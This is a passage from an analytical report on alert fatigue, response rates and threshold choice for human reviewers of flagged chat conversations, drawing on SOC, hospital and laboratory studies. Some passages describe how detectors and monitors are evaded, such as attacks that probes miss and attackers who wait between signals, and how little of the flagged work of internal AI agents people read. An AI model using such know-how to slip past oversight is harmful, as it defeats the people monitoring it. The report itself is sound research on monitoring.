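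| Share of matches detected | One update every 7.5 seconds | One update every 3.75 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Matches in 5% of updates | 88.5% | 55.7% |
| Matches in 20% of updates | 89.1% | 77.2% |

At the higher speed, people missed far more when matches were rare, but at the slower speed rarity made almost no difference. This difference between the speeds was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), and with six people in each condition the finding needs repeating. The effect of speed itself was clear. If the same pattern holds for reviewers, a service with few real alerts would gain more than a service with many from giving reviewers enough time per alert.

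The average detection rate also fell over time, from about 80% in the first three ten-minute periods to 69% in the fourth. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It did not occur in the condition with frequent matches and fast updates.

*Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* reports that hundreds of laboratory studies have found a decline in vigilance over time, sometimes within five minutes of the start, but the changes in its own task were very small. Reading a conversation for signs of manipulation is probably closer to this task than to matching numbers on a moving screen, so a service shouldn't assume that its reviewers will become less vigilant after half an hour.

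Past experience can also affect how people judge new alerts. In an experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012), summarised in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, one group trained on simulated intrusion alarms that were 52% real, and another on alarms that were 12% real. Both then judged a set in which 32% were real. The group that had trained with more real alarms caught more threats and made fewer false accusations. A change in caution alone would not explain both improvements, because more suspicious people catch more threats but also accuse more innocent users. The group had probably learned better what a threat looks like. A service could therefore train new reviewers on many known attacks, but it should also tell them how rare attacks will be at work.

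None of these experiments isolates habituation. To do that, researchers would have to repeat alarms that are all real, or change an alarm's appearance partway through and see whether people start responding again.

### Students and short sessions

Most of these experiments used students or other people without security experience. This matters less for the first reading of alerts, because many organisations give that work to beginners. But knowledge of a particular system is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. In another simulated intrusion task (Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, 2015), knowing the specific network helped people more than general expertise did. Roden reports that novices needed about 60 minutes for that task and experts about 25. Results from students may therefore overstate how much time an experienced reviewer loses to false alarms, since that reviewer can recognise a familiar harmless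 pattern at a glance.

Dixon and colleagues paid bonuses for performance, while participants in the intrusion-alarm experiment got course credit or a place in a prize draw however well they did. None of them risked a real break-in by dismissing an alarm or had to face a senior colleague after a wasted referral. At work, people might refer more cases for fear of a serious miss, or fewer because of complaints about false referrals.

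A greater limitation is that the sessions were short. In the intrusion-alarm experiment, people judged 50 alarms in less than 20 minutes on average. A reviewer at the imaginary service reads 60 conversations a day and about 300 a week. None of these experiments could show exhaustion, resignations or a loss of trust over months. Checking an alarm also took only around 20 seconds, compared with eight minutes for a conversation. Someone willing to spend 20 seconds checking a false alarm may not be willing to spend most of a working day on false alarms.

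Long experience could reduce the harm from false alarms, so the experiments do not necessarily understate it. Roden, who worked as a security analyst at the university while writing the thesis, suggests that analysts become comfortable with a high share of false alarms because these show them what normal activity looks like and make abnormal activity stand out. His experiment was too short to test this.

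## What happens in working security teams

Studies of security staff who handle alerts every day can show how people behave after months of false alarms, which a one-hour experiment can't. Most of the field evidence comes from security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor an organisation's computer systems and respond to attacks. Researchers have interviewed SOC analysts, counted their alerts and tested their judgement, but have rarely recorded which alerts the analysts opened or how quickly. Hospital researchers have measured responses more directly.

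### What analysts mean by a false positive

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, most of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often raise false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. Estimates of how many alerts were real varied widely, with one person saying 1 in 100 and another 50 in 200.

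The 99% in the paper's title is an estimate by one interviewee, a lead analyst at a company that monitors other organisations' networks. The analyst said that 99% of the company's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". Alahmadi and colleagues did not check how many alarms the team opened.

Other interviewees thought "false positive" was the wrong name for most of these alarms. An incident responder called them benign triggers, because the rule had worked and the activity had a legitimate business reason. One SOC has a client that sells a product called a drop table, apparently a fold-down side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale sets off an alarm for a database attack. The SOC can't switch the rule off, presumably because real attackers use the same words.

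Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers. Their interviews can't establish this, because the estimate and the explanation came from people at different companies and nobody counted the alarms. The distinction may still explain why the 18 SOC members Kokulu and colleagues had interviewed earlier complained about the volume of alerts but did not regard false positives as a serious problem. Analysts who think a rule is working correctly may not blame it for the extra reading.

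The interviewees said they take some alarms less seriously than others. They start with alarms from the tools they trust, and they give little weight to an alarm that comes with no explanation of why it went off. One said that when a badly written rule fires constantly, nobody has time to review all its alarms. They do take alarms seriously when they come from rules they wrote themselves for the network they monitor.

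Some analysts react to uncertainty by passing on more alarms. Interviewees said that staff in SOCs that work for outside clients are afraid of missing something, looking incompetent and possibly incurring fines, so they report alarms to the client to be safe. At a chat service, reviewers with the same worries might refer too many harmless conversations to senior colleagues, who would then spend time reviewing them again.

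These accounts show what analysts believe about their own behaviour. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited the analysts through senior contacts, and most of the SOCs were in the security industry, so other teams may behave differently.

### Four years of alerts at one centre

For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) obtained 115.6 million alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre at the University of Illinois whose security operations centre has nine members. A single network-monitoring tool raised all the alerts between 2018 and 2022. They sorted the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards by cause.

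| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True attacks, which broke into a system or did damage | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempts that failed | 3.9 million | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7.1 million | 49% |
| Unknown | 3.4 million | 24% |

The false alarm share depends almost entirely on which of these rows count as real. If only successful attacks count, 99.99% of the alerts were false. If failed attempts count too, the share falls to 73%, and if every unknown alert was also an attack or attempt, it falls to 49%. The last figure is an extreme case, because some of the unknown alerts were probably benign triggers. Yang and colleagues used that label only when they had clear evidence.

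The number of alerts is also a poor measure of how many separate decisions the analysts faced. The 1,114 alerts for true attacks came from three attacks, one of which produced 1,101. About 94% of the benign triggers came from three sources: security tests by outside firms the centre had hired, failures in the logging system, and other organisations' websites hosted on the centre's network. An analyst who recognises one of these sources can dismiss thousands of alerts together.

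An automatic system handled 44.9% of the alerts, mostly by blocking the sender, which left about 13,800 a day for the nine staff members. If all nine worked eight hours every day and did nothing else, they would have about 19 seconds for each alert. They can't have investigated most of these alerts individually, though Yang and colleagues did not record which ones the staff opened.

Despite this volume, the analysts seem to have noticed the alerts that mattered most. The centre knows of 11 successful attacks during the four years. The SOC discovered seven through the monitoring tool, and users or other parties reported the other four, none of which had produced a relevant alert. One of the seven raised a single alert on a day with 24,921 alerts. That attack involved an internal account mining cryptocurrency, and the team had written a rule for such activity after an earlier case. This fits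 what Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees said about trusting their own rules.

This is some evidence that a high share of false alarms does not inevitably make people overlook real attacks. The evidence is limited because the list leaves out any attack that nobody discovered, and the 3.4 million unexplained alerts could include some. The centre's records do show that the known misses happened because the tool raised no useful alert, so closer attention from the analysts would not have prevented them.

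In one attack, almost three and a half hours passed between the first alert and the response. At 3:42 on a November morning in 2021, an attacker got into a database server through an account that had no password. Two minutes later, the server began scanning outside machines and the first alert went off. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 7:11. By then the server had set off 1,100 alerts, compared with an average of 0.14 in four hours for a typical machine on the network.

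Alert fatigue could explain the delay, but so could the time of day. The SOC has fewer people at night, and across 20 years of incidents its staff discovered the most attacks between 8 and 10 in the morning. Yang and colleagues also found that the same attacker had scanned the network on five days about a month earlier, raising five alerts. Those scans looked like thousands of others, so ignoring them may have been reasonable given what the analysts knew.

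The centre's network is unusually open because researchers around the world need to use its computers. Companies with stricter firewalls would probably see fewer attempts and a different mix of benign triggers.

### Correct decisions without correct explanations

Opening an alert helps only if the analyst then judges it correctly. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 full-time analysts from one SOC in the German-speaking region. Each analyst had 30 minutes to decide whether each of six past alarms from that SOC was real or false, and to write down why. They used their usual tools. Four of the alarms were false and two were real.

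The analysts made 60 correct decisions out of 72 (83%). Three coders then checked whether each explanation gave the actual cause of the alarm or would help another analyst. Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions (37%) had an adequate explanation. The abstract gives 39%, and the individual analysts' results add up to 23, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it is well under half.

| Case | Correct decisions (of 12) | Adequate explanations (of 12) |
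|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for weaknesses (false) | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' permitted traffic (false) | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with an attacker's server (real) | 9 | 5 |
| Routine Windows connection check (false) | 9 | 2 |
| Unstable Wi-Fi connection (false) | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script (real) | 10 | 4 |

The analysts were right in 19 of 24 decisions on the two real alarms. In the other five, they wrongly dismissed the alarm four times and left it unanswered once. They were right in 41 of 48 decisions on the false alarms, so they were about equally good at both.

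The gap between decision and explanation was clearest with the developers' traffic. Eleven analysts correctly called it harmless, but only one could say that a firewall rule specifically allowed it. Some of the others said it had felt normal. Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts rely on intuition and experience, or at least can't put their reasoning into words.

Intuition of this kind works as long as the harmless patterns stay the same, but an attacker who imitates a familiar pattern could get past it. Relying on intuition also makes reviewers' decisions less useful as labels. A chat service that uses dismissed conversations to reset its threshold needs to know whether reviewers found a harmless explanation or just thought the conversation looked familiar.

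The analysts' reasoning may have been better than their written answers. Most of them said they had too little time, they had little practice in writing such explanations, and they received no reward for doing well. Which answers count as correct is also open to some dispute. In a footnote, Moosmann and colleagues call the Windows connection check "a true alarm" because the machine involved should never have produced that traffic, but everywhere else they count it as false. If the alarm was true, the analysts made 54 correct decisions instead of 60, or 75%.

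One of the three weakest performers finished in 18 minutes, expressed high confidence and did not look at the detailed fields in the alerts. A person with alert fatigue might behave this way. But the exercise did not measure how many false alarms each analyst had dealt with before, so its results can't show whether that experience is linked to careless reading. The analysts also knew that researchers would check their answers, which probably made most of them more careful than usual.

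Moosmann and colleagues also summarise a smaller exercise by Kersten and colleagues, in which four analysts each judged ten alerts and got 36 of the 40 decisions right. The analysts took a median of ten minutes per alert while describing their thoughts aloud, so the imaginary service's eight minutes per conversation is a plausible pace for a careful first reading.

### Surveys of alerts that nobody investigates

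Exercises like these make people answer every alert, so they can't show what share of alerts goes unread at work. Several companies have published estimates, but all of them sell software for detecting or investigating attacks, and a large backlog helps to sell it.

TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026) reports a survey by Vectra AI, which makes threat-detection software. BriefGlance's *AI Overload* (2026) covers a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, for Crogl, which sells a security operations platform. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), by the marketing director of Prophet Security, describes a survey from that company, which sells AI tools for investigating alerts.

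| Sponsor | Respondents | Alerts a day | Share not investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectra AI | 1,450 | 2,992 on average | 63% "unaddressed" |
| Crogl | 649 | thousands on average | 63% |
| Prophet Security | 250 | median about 100, mean close to 1,000 | mean 28%, median 22% |

The estimates differ by more than a factor of two, and the surveys may not be measuring the same thing. An alert can be "addressed" by software without anyone investigating it. The method of averaging also matters. Suppose one team gets 100 alerts and leaves 10 unread, while another gets 10,000 and leaves 6,000 unread. The teams' average unread share is 35%, but about 60% of all the alerts went unread.

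Changes from year to year are equally hard to interpret. Prophet Security's *AI SOC Adoption Trends* (2025) put the share of alerts that were not investigated at about 40%, and a year later the figure was 28%. Teams may have improved, or the company may have surveyed different teams.

Many respondents probably estimated their answers. The SANS Institute's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025) reports that 69% of SOCs still compile their metrics manually or mostly manually. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) mentions Crogl's sponsorship but finds the results credible because they match what practitioners have said for years. That isn't independent confirmation, because the survey is also based on what practitioners say.

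Even accurate shares of ignored alerts would not show that false alarms caused the neglect. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports that respondents to Prophet's survey blamed a lack of time or staff. An understaffed team would leave alerts unread even if every alert were real. With Corll's detector and 1 attack in 1,000 conversations, the imaginary service's reviewers would leave 77% of alerts unread even if they stayed fully attentive and trusted the detector completely.

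Analysts can also have good reason to leave an alert unread. The break-in at the Illinois centre set off 1,101 alerts. An analyst who opened one, understood the attack and disconnected the server would have done the job well, but a simple count would still show 1,100 uninvestigated alerts.

Understaffing could also produce both problems, because a team with too few people lacks the time to correct the bad rules that cause false alarms and to read all its alerts. Separating these effects would require comparing teams with similar workloads but different false alarm shares, or following one team before and after its false alarms fell, and none of these surveys did either.

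In Prophet's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored later proved to be important. The survey doesn't include the number of ignored alerts that were harmless, so we can't calculate how often an ignored alert was important. A team that gets 100 alerts a day and leaves 22% unread ignores about 8,000 a year. If three of those proved important, the rate would be about 1 in 2,700. Those three could still do serious harm, so the low rate alone doesn't show that ignoring the alerts was the right choice.

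Prophet's survey also found that forty percent of respondents had switched off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the resources to investigate its alerts. The question combined the two groups, so the number who had switched one off is unknown. Switching off a rule makes the response rate look better because there are fewer alerts to answer, but attacks that only that rule would have caught no longer produce alerts, so they don't show up in a count of unread alerts either.

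The causes are also uncertain in well-known cases of ignored alerts. In 2013, attackers stole customers' card details from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool had spotted their software, and a security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been sceptical of the alarm. That is plausible, but they don't say how many false alarms the tool had raised before, so we can't tell whether false alarms were the reason.

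### Timed responses in hospitals

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or oxygen level crosses a limit, and most of these alarms need no action. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues used video to time nurses' responses. They observed 36 nurses for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded. An alarm counted as actionable only if it was correct and the patient needed treatment or a consultation. In intensive care, 87% of clinical alarms were non-actionable, as were 99% of those on the ordinary ward.

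The researchers timed responses to alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They compared response times when the same patient had set off fewer than 30, 30 to 79, or 80 or more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. Nurses in both intensive care and the ward responded more slowly as the number rose. Unlike the SOC surveys, this study recorded actual behaviour and linked it to recent exposure to non-actionable alarms.

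It still does not prove that the false alarms caused the delay. A nurse may know that a particular patient's movements disturb the sensor, and so may reasonably take longer to respond. The nurse may also have been busy with someone else. Bonafide and colleagues say only that alarm fatigue could explain the pattern, and recommend that later studies also measure workload.

Ancker and colleagues studied a different kind of alert in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017). They used the electronic records of 112 primary care clinicians to measure how often the clinicians accepted computer reminders, such as a reminder that a patient was due for a test. The likelihood of acceptance fell by 30% with each additional reminder during the same visit, and by a further 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the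 share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

The number of alerts clinicians faced at once, and how many of them were repeats, seemed to matter more than long exposure. When the clinic introduced new reminders, acceptance did not show the steady fall over time that habituation would predict. A heavy workload by itself did not explain the decline in acceptance either, since clinicians who had more appointments or patients were no less likely to accept alerts.

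Nurses and doctors know that a mistake can harm a patient, yet false alarms still changed their behaviour, which makes it more likely that false alarms also affect professional security staff. The proportion of actionable alarms was also similar, at about 13% in intensive care and 1% on the wards, compared with the 7% precision calculated earlier for Corll's detector. Ancker and colleagues' finding on repeated alerts suggests that a chat service should monitor how operators respond when the same harmless user keeps setting off alerts.

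These effect sizes don't transfer to chat review. A nurse has to leave one patient to check on another, while reading alerts is a chat reviewer's main task. A patient monitor's alarm may stop by itself before anyone arrives, but a flagged conversation stays in the queue. Rejecting a reminder can also be the right medical decision, so a lower acceptance rate may not mean clinicians missed more. Unlike patients, attackers may try to hide among false alarms.

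### The account that OpenAI banned but did not refer

One case involving a chat service is public in some detail. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, Canada, then killed herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had flagged and banned a ChatGPT account of hers about eight months earlier without telling the police.

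Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and the company sent it to human review. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to notify the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not notify the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

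The alert threshold therefore worked in this case. The software raised an alert, people read it and the company took action against the account. OpenAI decided not to notify the police based on a separate threshold, which it expressed in words instead of a score. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* gives the wording as "credible or imminent planning". A believable plan for some time next year would qualify if either condition is enough, but not if the rule requires both.

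O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. They now allow that a user may be dangerous without having mentioned a target, a weapon or a date in the conversation. Experts in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases. Under these criteria, she writes, the company would refer the account if it discovered it today.

This effectively lowers the referral threshold, with the same trade-off as lowering a score threshold, because the company will report more people who are planning violence and more who are not. O'Leary acknowledges the conflict between users' privacy and public safety, but does not estimate how often the company would report harmless users or miss dangerous ones. The new criteria would catch this account, but that is weak evidence that they are good, since the company already knew how the case ended. A better test would be to apply them to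 all the accounts banned for violent content and count how many harmless users the company would report to the police.

The timing of the change is also unclear. O'Leary places it "several months ago", which could mean OpenAI loosened the criteria before the killings. Global News asked the company for the date but got no answer. OpenAI's 2026 public account of its safety work still describes the test for notifying police as an imminent and credible risk to others, so the main wording has not changed, though reviewers may now interpret it more broadly.

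After police named the killer, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. Its system for recognising banned users who return had failed to detect it. O'Leary promises to improve that system and to periodically reassess the thresholds the company's software uses to detect possible violence. The letter does not include the current thresholds or the direction in which they might change.

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, argued that companies should not set their own reporting thresholds and called for a national minimum standard. Canadian privacy law did not require private companies to report troubling behaviour to the police. A common standard would make companies' decisions more consistent, but someone would still have to decide how many harmless people the police should investigate for each real threat.

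Neither the letter nor the news reports connect the decision to alert fatigue. They don't mention how many alerts the reviewers had that day, how long they spent on this one or how many earlier alerts had been false. A heavy caseload could have influenced the reviewers, but the published explanation is that they read the conversations and judged that the case did not meet the test, which would have been the same with fewer false alarms.

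### Response rates for alerts on conversations

No one, including OpenAI and Microsoft, appears to have published the share of alerts on users' conversations that reviewers open or act on. Researchers would need that figure to find out whether reviewers at chat services respond less as false alarms increase.

Clinicians have checked alerts on a mental-health chatbot called Ash, though for a different purpose. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes an audit of 20,000 conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. An AI model judged each conversation four times, and clinicians reviewed conversations it flagged. They confirmed 80 cases that the chatbot's own safety classifier had missed. In three of those, the system as a whole had also failed.

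In the audit's sample of 10,000 conversations from September 2025, the AI judge flagged 576 at least once. It flagged 318 of these in only one or two of its four runs, and the clinicians found no failures of the whole system among those 318. Requiring three flags out of four would have cut their reading by 55% without losing any of the failures they found. By the rule of three, up to about 1% of the 318 could still have been failures. But this was a planned audit, so it can't show how often staff respond to alerts on an ordinary day.

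The nearest published figures on human review concern AI agents that work inside AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compiles them from the companies' own reports. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its internal agents' work each week. Other AI systems filter and summarise these, and people read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or 0.05%.

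OpenAI's corresponding figure is between 0.001% and 0.01%, but it is a share of all its internal coding agents' work, not of the alerts, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, present such numbers as a sign that human oversight is weakening. They may be right, but the figures are not evidence of alert fatigue. At Anthropic, software removes most of the flagged transcripts before a person sees them.

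## Choosing the threshold and the review load together

To stop an attack that has raised an alert, a service with human reviewers also needs someone to open the alert and recognise it as an attack. The whole chain is

attacks stopped = *A* × *r* × ρ × *q*,

where *A* is the number of attacks, *r* is recall, ρ is the response rate and *q* is the chance that a reviewer who reads a real attack judges it correctly. The formula assumes that the reviewer acts in time.

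A lower threshold raises *r* but also adds alerts, most of them false when attacks are rare. As a result, ρ may fall because reviewers run out of time or lose trust in the alerts, and the low-prevalence effect could reduce *q* as well. The threshold with the largest product can therefore be stricter than the one that looks best for the detector alone.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, wrote about alarms in cockpits, automated factories and power-station control rooms. They treated the alarm and the operator as a single detection system in which both observe the same process imperfectly and some of their errors coincide. Designers usually choose the setting that gives the alarm alone the best detection and false alarm rates. Sorkin and Woods showed mathematically that this setting does not give the best results for the pair, and that the joint result is very sensitive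 to how the operator divides attention. They concluded that designers could gain a lot by adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload.

Wickens and Colcombe also infer from the same analysis that an operator with an alarm may outperform one without only if the alarm's false alarm rate is fairly low. That comparison matters less for a chat service, because five people can't read 100,000 conversations a day without an alarm.

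### Three hundred readings a day

When 1 in 1,000 is an attack, Corll's detector raises 1,290 alerts a day at the imaginary service, and the reviewers have time for 300. If they pick them at random, they find about 21 of the day's 100 attacks. A stricter threshold with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise only 160 alerts. The reviewers would read them all and find 60 attacks.

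The table adds four more invented operating points. Its last three columns give the number of attacks found each day under different assumptions about the response rate, if reviewers pick alerts at random and correctly identify every attack they read.

| Recall | False positive rate | Alerts | Precision | Found, limited only by time | Found, mild decline | Found, probability matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
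| 91% | 1.2% | 1,290 | 7% | 21 | 21 | 6 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 580 | 14% | 41 | 41 | 11 |
| 70% | 0.23% | 300 | 23% | **70** | **43** | 16 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 160 | 38% | 60 | 41 | 23 |
| 50% | 0.05% | 100 | 50% | 50 | 38 | **25** |
| 30% | 0.01% | 40 | 75% | 30 | 26 | 23 |

If reviewers' time is the only limit, the best threshold raises exactly as many alerts as they can read, which here is 300. When there are more alerts than that, reviewers find 300 × precision attacks, so a stricter threshold helps as long as it raises precision. Once they can read every alert, making the threshold stricter only makes them miss more attacks.

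The rule for setting a threshold by weighing misses against false alarms gives a very different answer when applied to the detector alone. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the first row is the best of the six, since the detector misses only nine attacks. But the reviewers then leave another 70 attacks unread, which illustrates Sorkin and Woods's result.

The limit gets tighter as traffic grows. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated the computer systems of a very large company and measured the share of attacks each detection method found with at most ten false alarms a day. When the simulated company grew tenfold, that share halved. If the chat service grew tenfold but kept the same five reviewers, they could find at most 300 of its 1,000 daily attacks, even with a perfect detector.

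### When the response rate falls with precision

The last two columns of the table add a loss of trust. Under probability matching, the response rate equals precision. The mild version assumes that they open half of all alerts regardless, and the other half in proportion to precision:

ρ = 0.5 + 0.5 × precision,

or the share they have time for, if that is smaller.

Probability matching moves the best threshold from 70% recall to 50%. The mild decline reduces the number of attacks found but doesn't change the best threshold. A falling response rate therefore justifies a stricter threshold only if it falls steeply enough to outweigh the extra attacks that the looser threshold catches.

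If reviewers misjudge alerts equally often at every precision, their errors don't change the best threshold. A *q* of 79%, the rate for real alarms in Moosmann and colleagues' test, would cut every figure by about a fifth. If reviewers recognise attacks less well when attacks are rarer among the alerts, the best threshold would be stricter still.

Wickens and Colcombe's finding that extra false alarms can be worthwhile is consistent with this. In their aviation experiments, lowering the threshold cut the alert system's misses from 10 to 4 and raised its false alarms from 10 to 16. Precision fell only from 78% to 72%. At the chat service, raising recall from 60% to 91% would cut precision from 38% to 7%.

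### Reading the highest scores first

Much of the loss comes from choosing alerts at random. If the reviewers sort the 1,290 alerts by score and start at the top, the first 300 are the same conversations they would have received with the 70% threshold. They find 70 attacks, compared with 60 at the stricter threshold. The overall response rate is still 23%, but it is 77% for real attacks.

Sorting by score also helps reviewers who have lost trust in the alerts. Suppose they open only 70 of the day's 300 alerts, as probability matching would predict at a precision of 23%. A random 70 would contain about 16 attacks, while the 70 highest-scoring alerts would contain around 40, based on the last two rows of the table.

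Sorting alerts by score can't rank those with tied scores, and reviewers can't choose alerts that haven't arrived yet. Reviewing the highest-scoring alert in the queue each time gets close to the ideal order, but low-scoring alerts may then wait for days. In practice, the lowest score that reviewers reach becomes the threshold, even if the official one is much lower.

A service could also show reviewers how confident the detector is. Wickens and Colcombe compared simple alerts with three-level ones, which added an amber warning for uncertain cases. They found that the extra level had no overall benefit. In their first experiment, with 12 student pilots, it shortened response times when the pilots' main task was easy and lengthened them when it was hard.

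### A second check before the reviewer

In a cascade, a cheap detector examines every conversation and a more expensive one examines only those the first can't settle. If the second detector checks every alert from the first, and its rates apply to those alerts, then

recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂ and false positive rate = *f*₁ × *f*₂.

Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the real alerts from Corll's detector and 10% of the false ones. The reviewers then get about 82 real alerts and 120 false ones, and have time to read them all. By tightening the threshold or sorting the queue, they could find only 70 attacks. To beat 70, the second check has to keep more than 77% of the real alerts and remove enough false ones that the total left is no more than the 300 alerts the reviewers can read.

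OpenAI's *chatgpt agent*, a safety report on a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use other tools, describes a working cascade for biological threats. A fast classifier first checks whether content is about biology. OpenAI set its threshold for a recall of at least 95%, and it caught 96% of biology content in testing. A slower model then checks whether the content is dangerous. In a deliberately difficult test, it caught 83.8% of dangerous examples, with a precision of 64.7%. Multiplying the two recalls gives a rough estimate of about 80% for the whole cascade. The estimate is rough because the tests used different material and dangerous content may be easier to recognise as biology than average biology content.

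Kramár and colleagues tested a two-threshold cascade in which Gemini 2.5 Flash judges only the prompts whose scores fall in a middle band. It costs about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything, but this saves computing rather than reviewers' time. In their tests, Flash alone flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts and the probe they selected flagged 0.7%. On the imaginary service, those rates would mean about 300 and 700 false alerts a day.

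The second model also can't correct a confident mistake by the first, because Flash never sees an attack that the probe scores below the middle band. At its chosen threshold, the probe missed 26% of generated multi-turn attacks and Flash missed 14%. Operators worried about gradual attacks should therefore check how the probe scores them before setting the lower edge of the band.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for conversations in which an AI system's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. At a 1% false positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language model caught 55%. They also sent the band of conversations closest to the probe's median score to a language model and averaged the two scores. This combination did better than either method alone using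 the same amount of computation. However, a band that works in a balanced test may be in the wrong place for real traffic.

But half of McKenzie and colleagues' test conversations were high-stakes, so the median score was near the boundary between the two groups. When only 1 conversation in 1,000 is an attack, the median conversation is an ordinary one, and sending conversations with similar scores to an expensive model would mostly be wasted effort. The band of scores sent to that model needs to be much higher, around where attacks begin to appear.

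### Grouping alerts and adding up risk

Reviewing accounts instead of single conversations can raise precision, unless the false alarms cluster in a few accounts too. Risk-based alerting deals with part of that problem by adding up weighted signals for each account and raising one alert when the total is high enough. Canale's version updates an account's risk *R* with each new signal of weight *w*:

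*R* ← 1 − (1 − *R*)(1 − *w*).

Three successive signals of 0.4 raise an account's risk to 0.40, 0.64 and then 0.78, so the account passes the alert threshold of 0.7 at the third signal. The risk halves every six hours without new signals. This limits false alarms from long-running accounts, but it also means a patient attacker can avoid an alert by waiting between signals.

The weight depends on how common the signal is. If a rule gives a score *s* and fires *n* times a day across all accounts, the weight in the version Canale recommends is

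*w* = *s* / (1 + *n*/10).

A role-play rule that scores 0.5 and fires 90 times a day gets a weight of 0.05. Even ten such signals in quick succession raise an account's score to only 0.40, so someone who enjoys role-play doesn't keep setting off alerts. But an attack that uses a common pattern gets the same low weight.

Canale also passed part of each signal on to linked people, devices and services. With a budget of ten false alarms a day, this raised recall from 62% to 81% on attacks that left traces in several systems. Canale describes such results as best cases, because the simulation recorded every link perfectly. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the methods found the simulated intruders within the budget only once. A chat service could link accounts by payment card or device, but it would have fewer links to use.

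Another method groups similar alerts, regardless of who caused them. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) notes that an analyst can then handle related alerts as a group instead of one at a time. *Carbon Filter* (2024) reports that clustering alerts by the computer commands behind them removed 82% of false alarms and misclassified at most 0.1% of malicious alerts.

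At those rates, the imaginary service's 1,290 alerts would shrink to about 307, with nearly all 91 attacks still among them. That would almost solve the capacity problem, but the result probably won't carry over fully to conversations, because computers run the same commands repeatedly, while two harmless conversations about the same subject rarely use the same words.

### Responses that need no reviewer

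A service can use a loose threshold for automatic measures and a strict one for human review. In OpenAI's cascade for biological threats, software blocks unsafe content immediately. OpenAI aims for high recall, so it accepts that the software will sometimes block harmless uses. Human review happens at the account level, where biological-threat experts and automated systems look for users to ban.

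Suppose the AI system in the imaginary service answers more cautiously once a conversation crosses the 91% threshold, and this stops half of the attacks it applies to. The reviewers read the 300 highest-scoring conversations and find 70 attacks. Caution stops about ten of the other 21 attacks that cross the threshold, so about 80 are found or stopped. The cautious answers also take effect immediately, whereas a reviewer needs at least eight minutes. However, about 1,200 harmless conversations a day get less helpful answers.

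The strength of the automatic measure should depend on how easily the user can recover from a mistake. Giving a more general answer or asking the user to rephrase does little harm to an innocent user, so a low-precision alert can trigger either one. Closing an account does much more harm, and at the 91% threshold more than nine in ten of the people affected would be innocent.

### Triage by language models

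Companies increasingly use language models to read alerts first, closing some and passing the rest to people. In Canale's simulation, a language model removed 90% of the false alarms it received but also closed the cases of 31% to 44% of the attacks. At those rates, only 51 to 63 of the attacks among the imaginary service's 1,290 alerts would reach the reviewers. The reviewers would do better to sort the queue and read the top 300 alerts.

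*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common agent designs on 1,247 security alerts, letting each one search the surrounding records. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Many errors followed searches that found nothing. After such searches, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty result may only mean that the search was a poor one. Asking a model to review its own decision made the results worse, and in one design it corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

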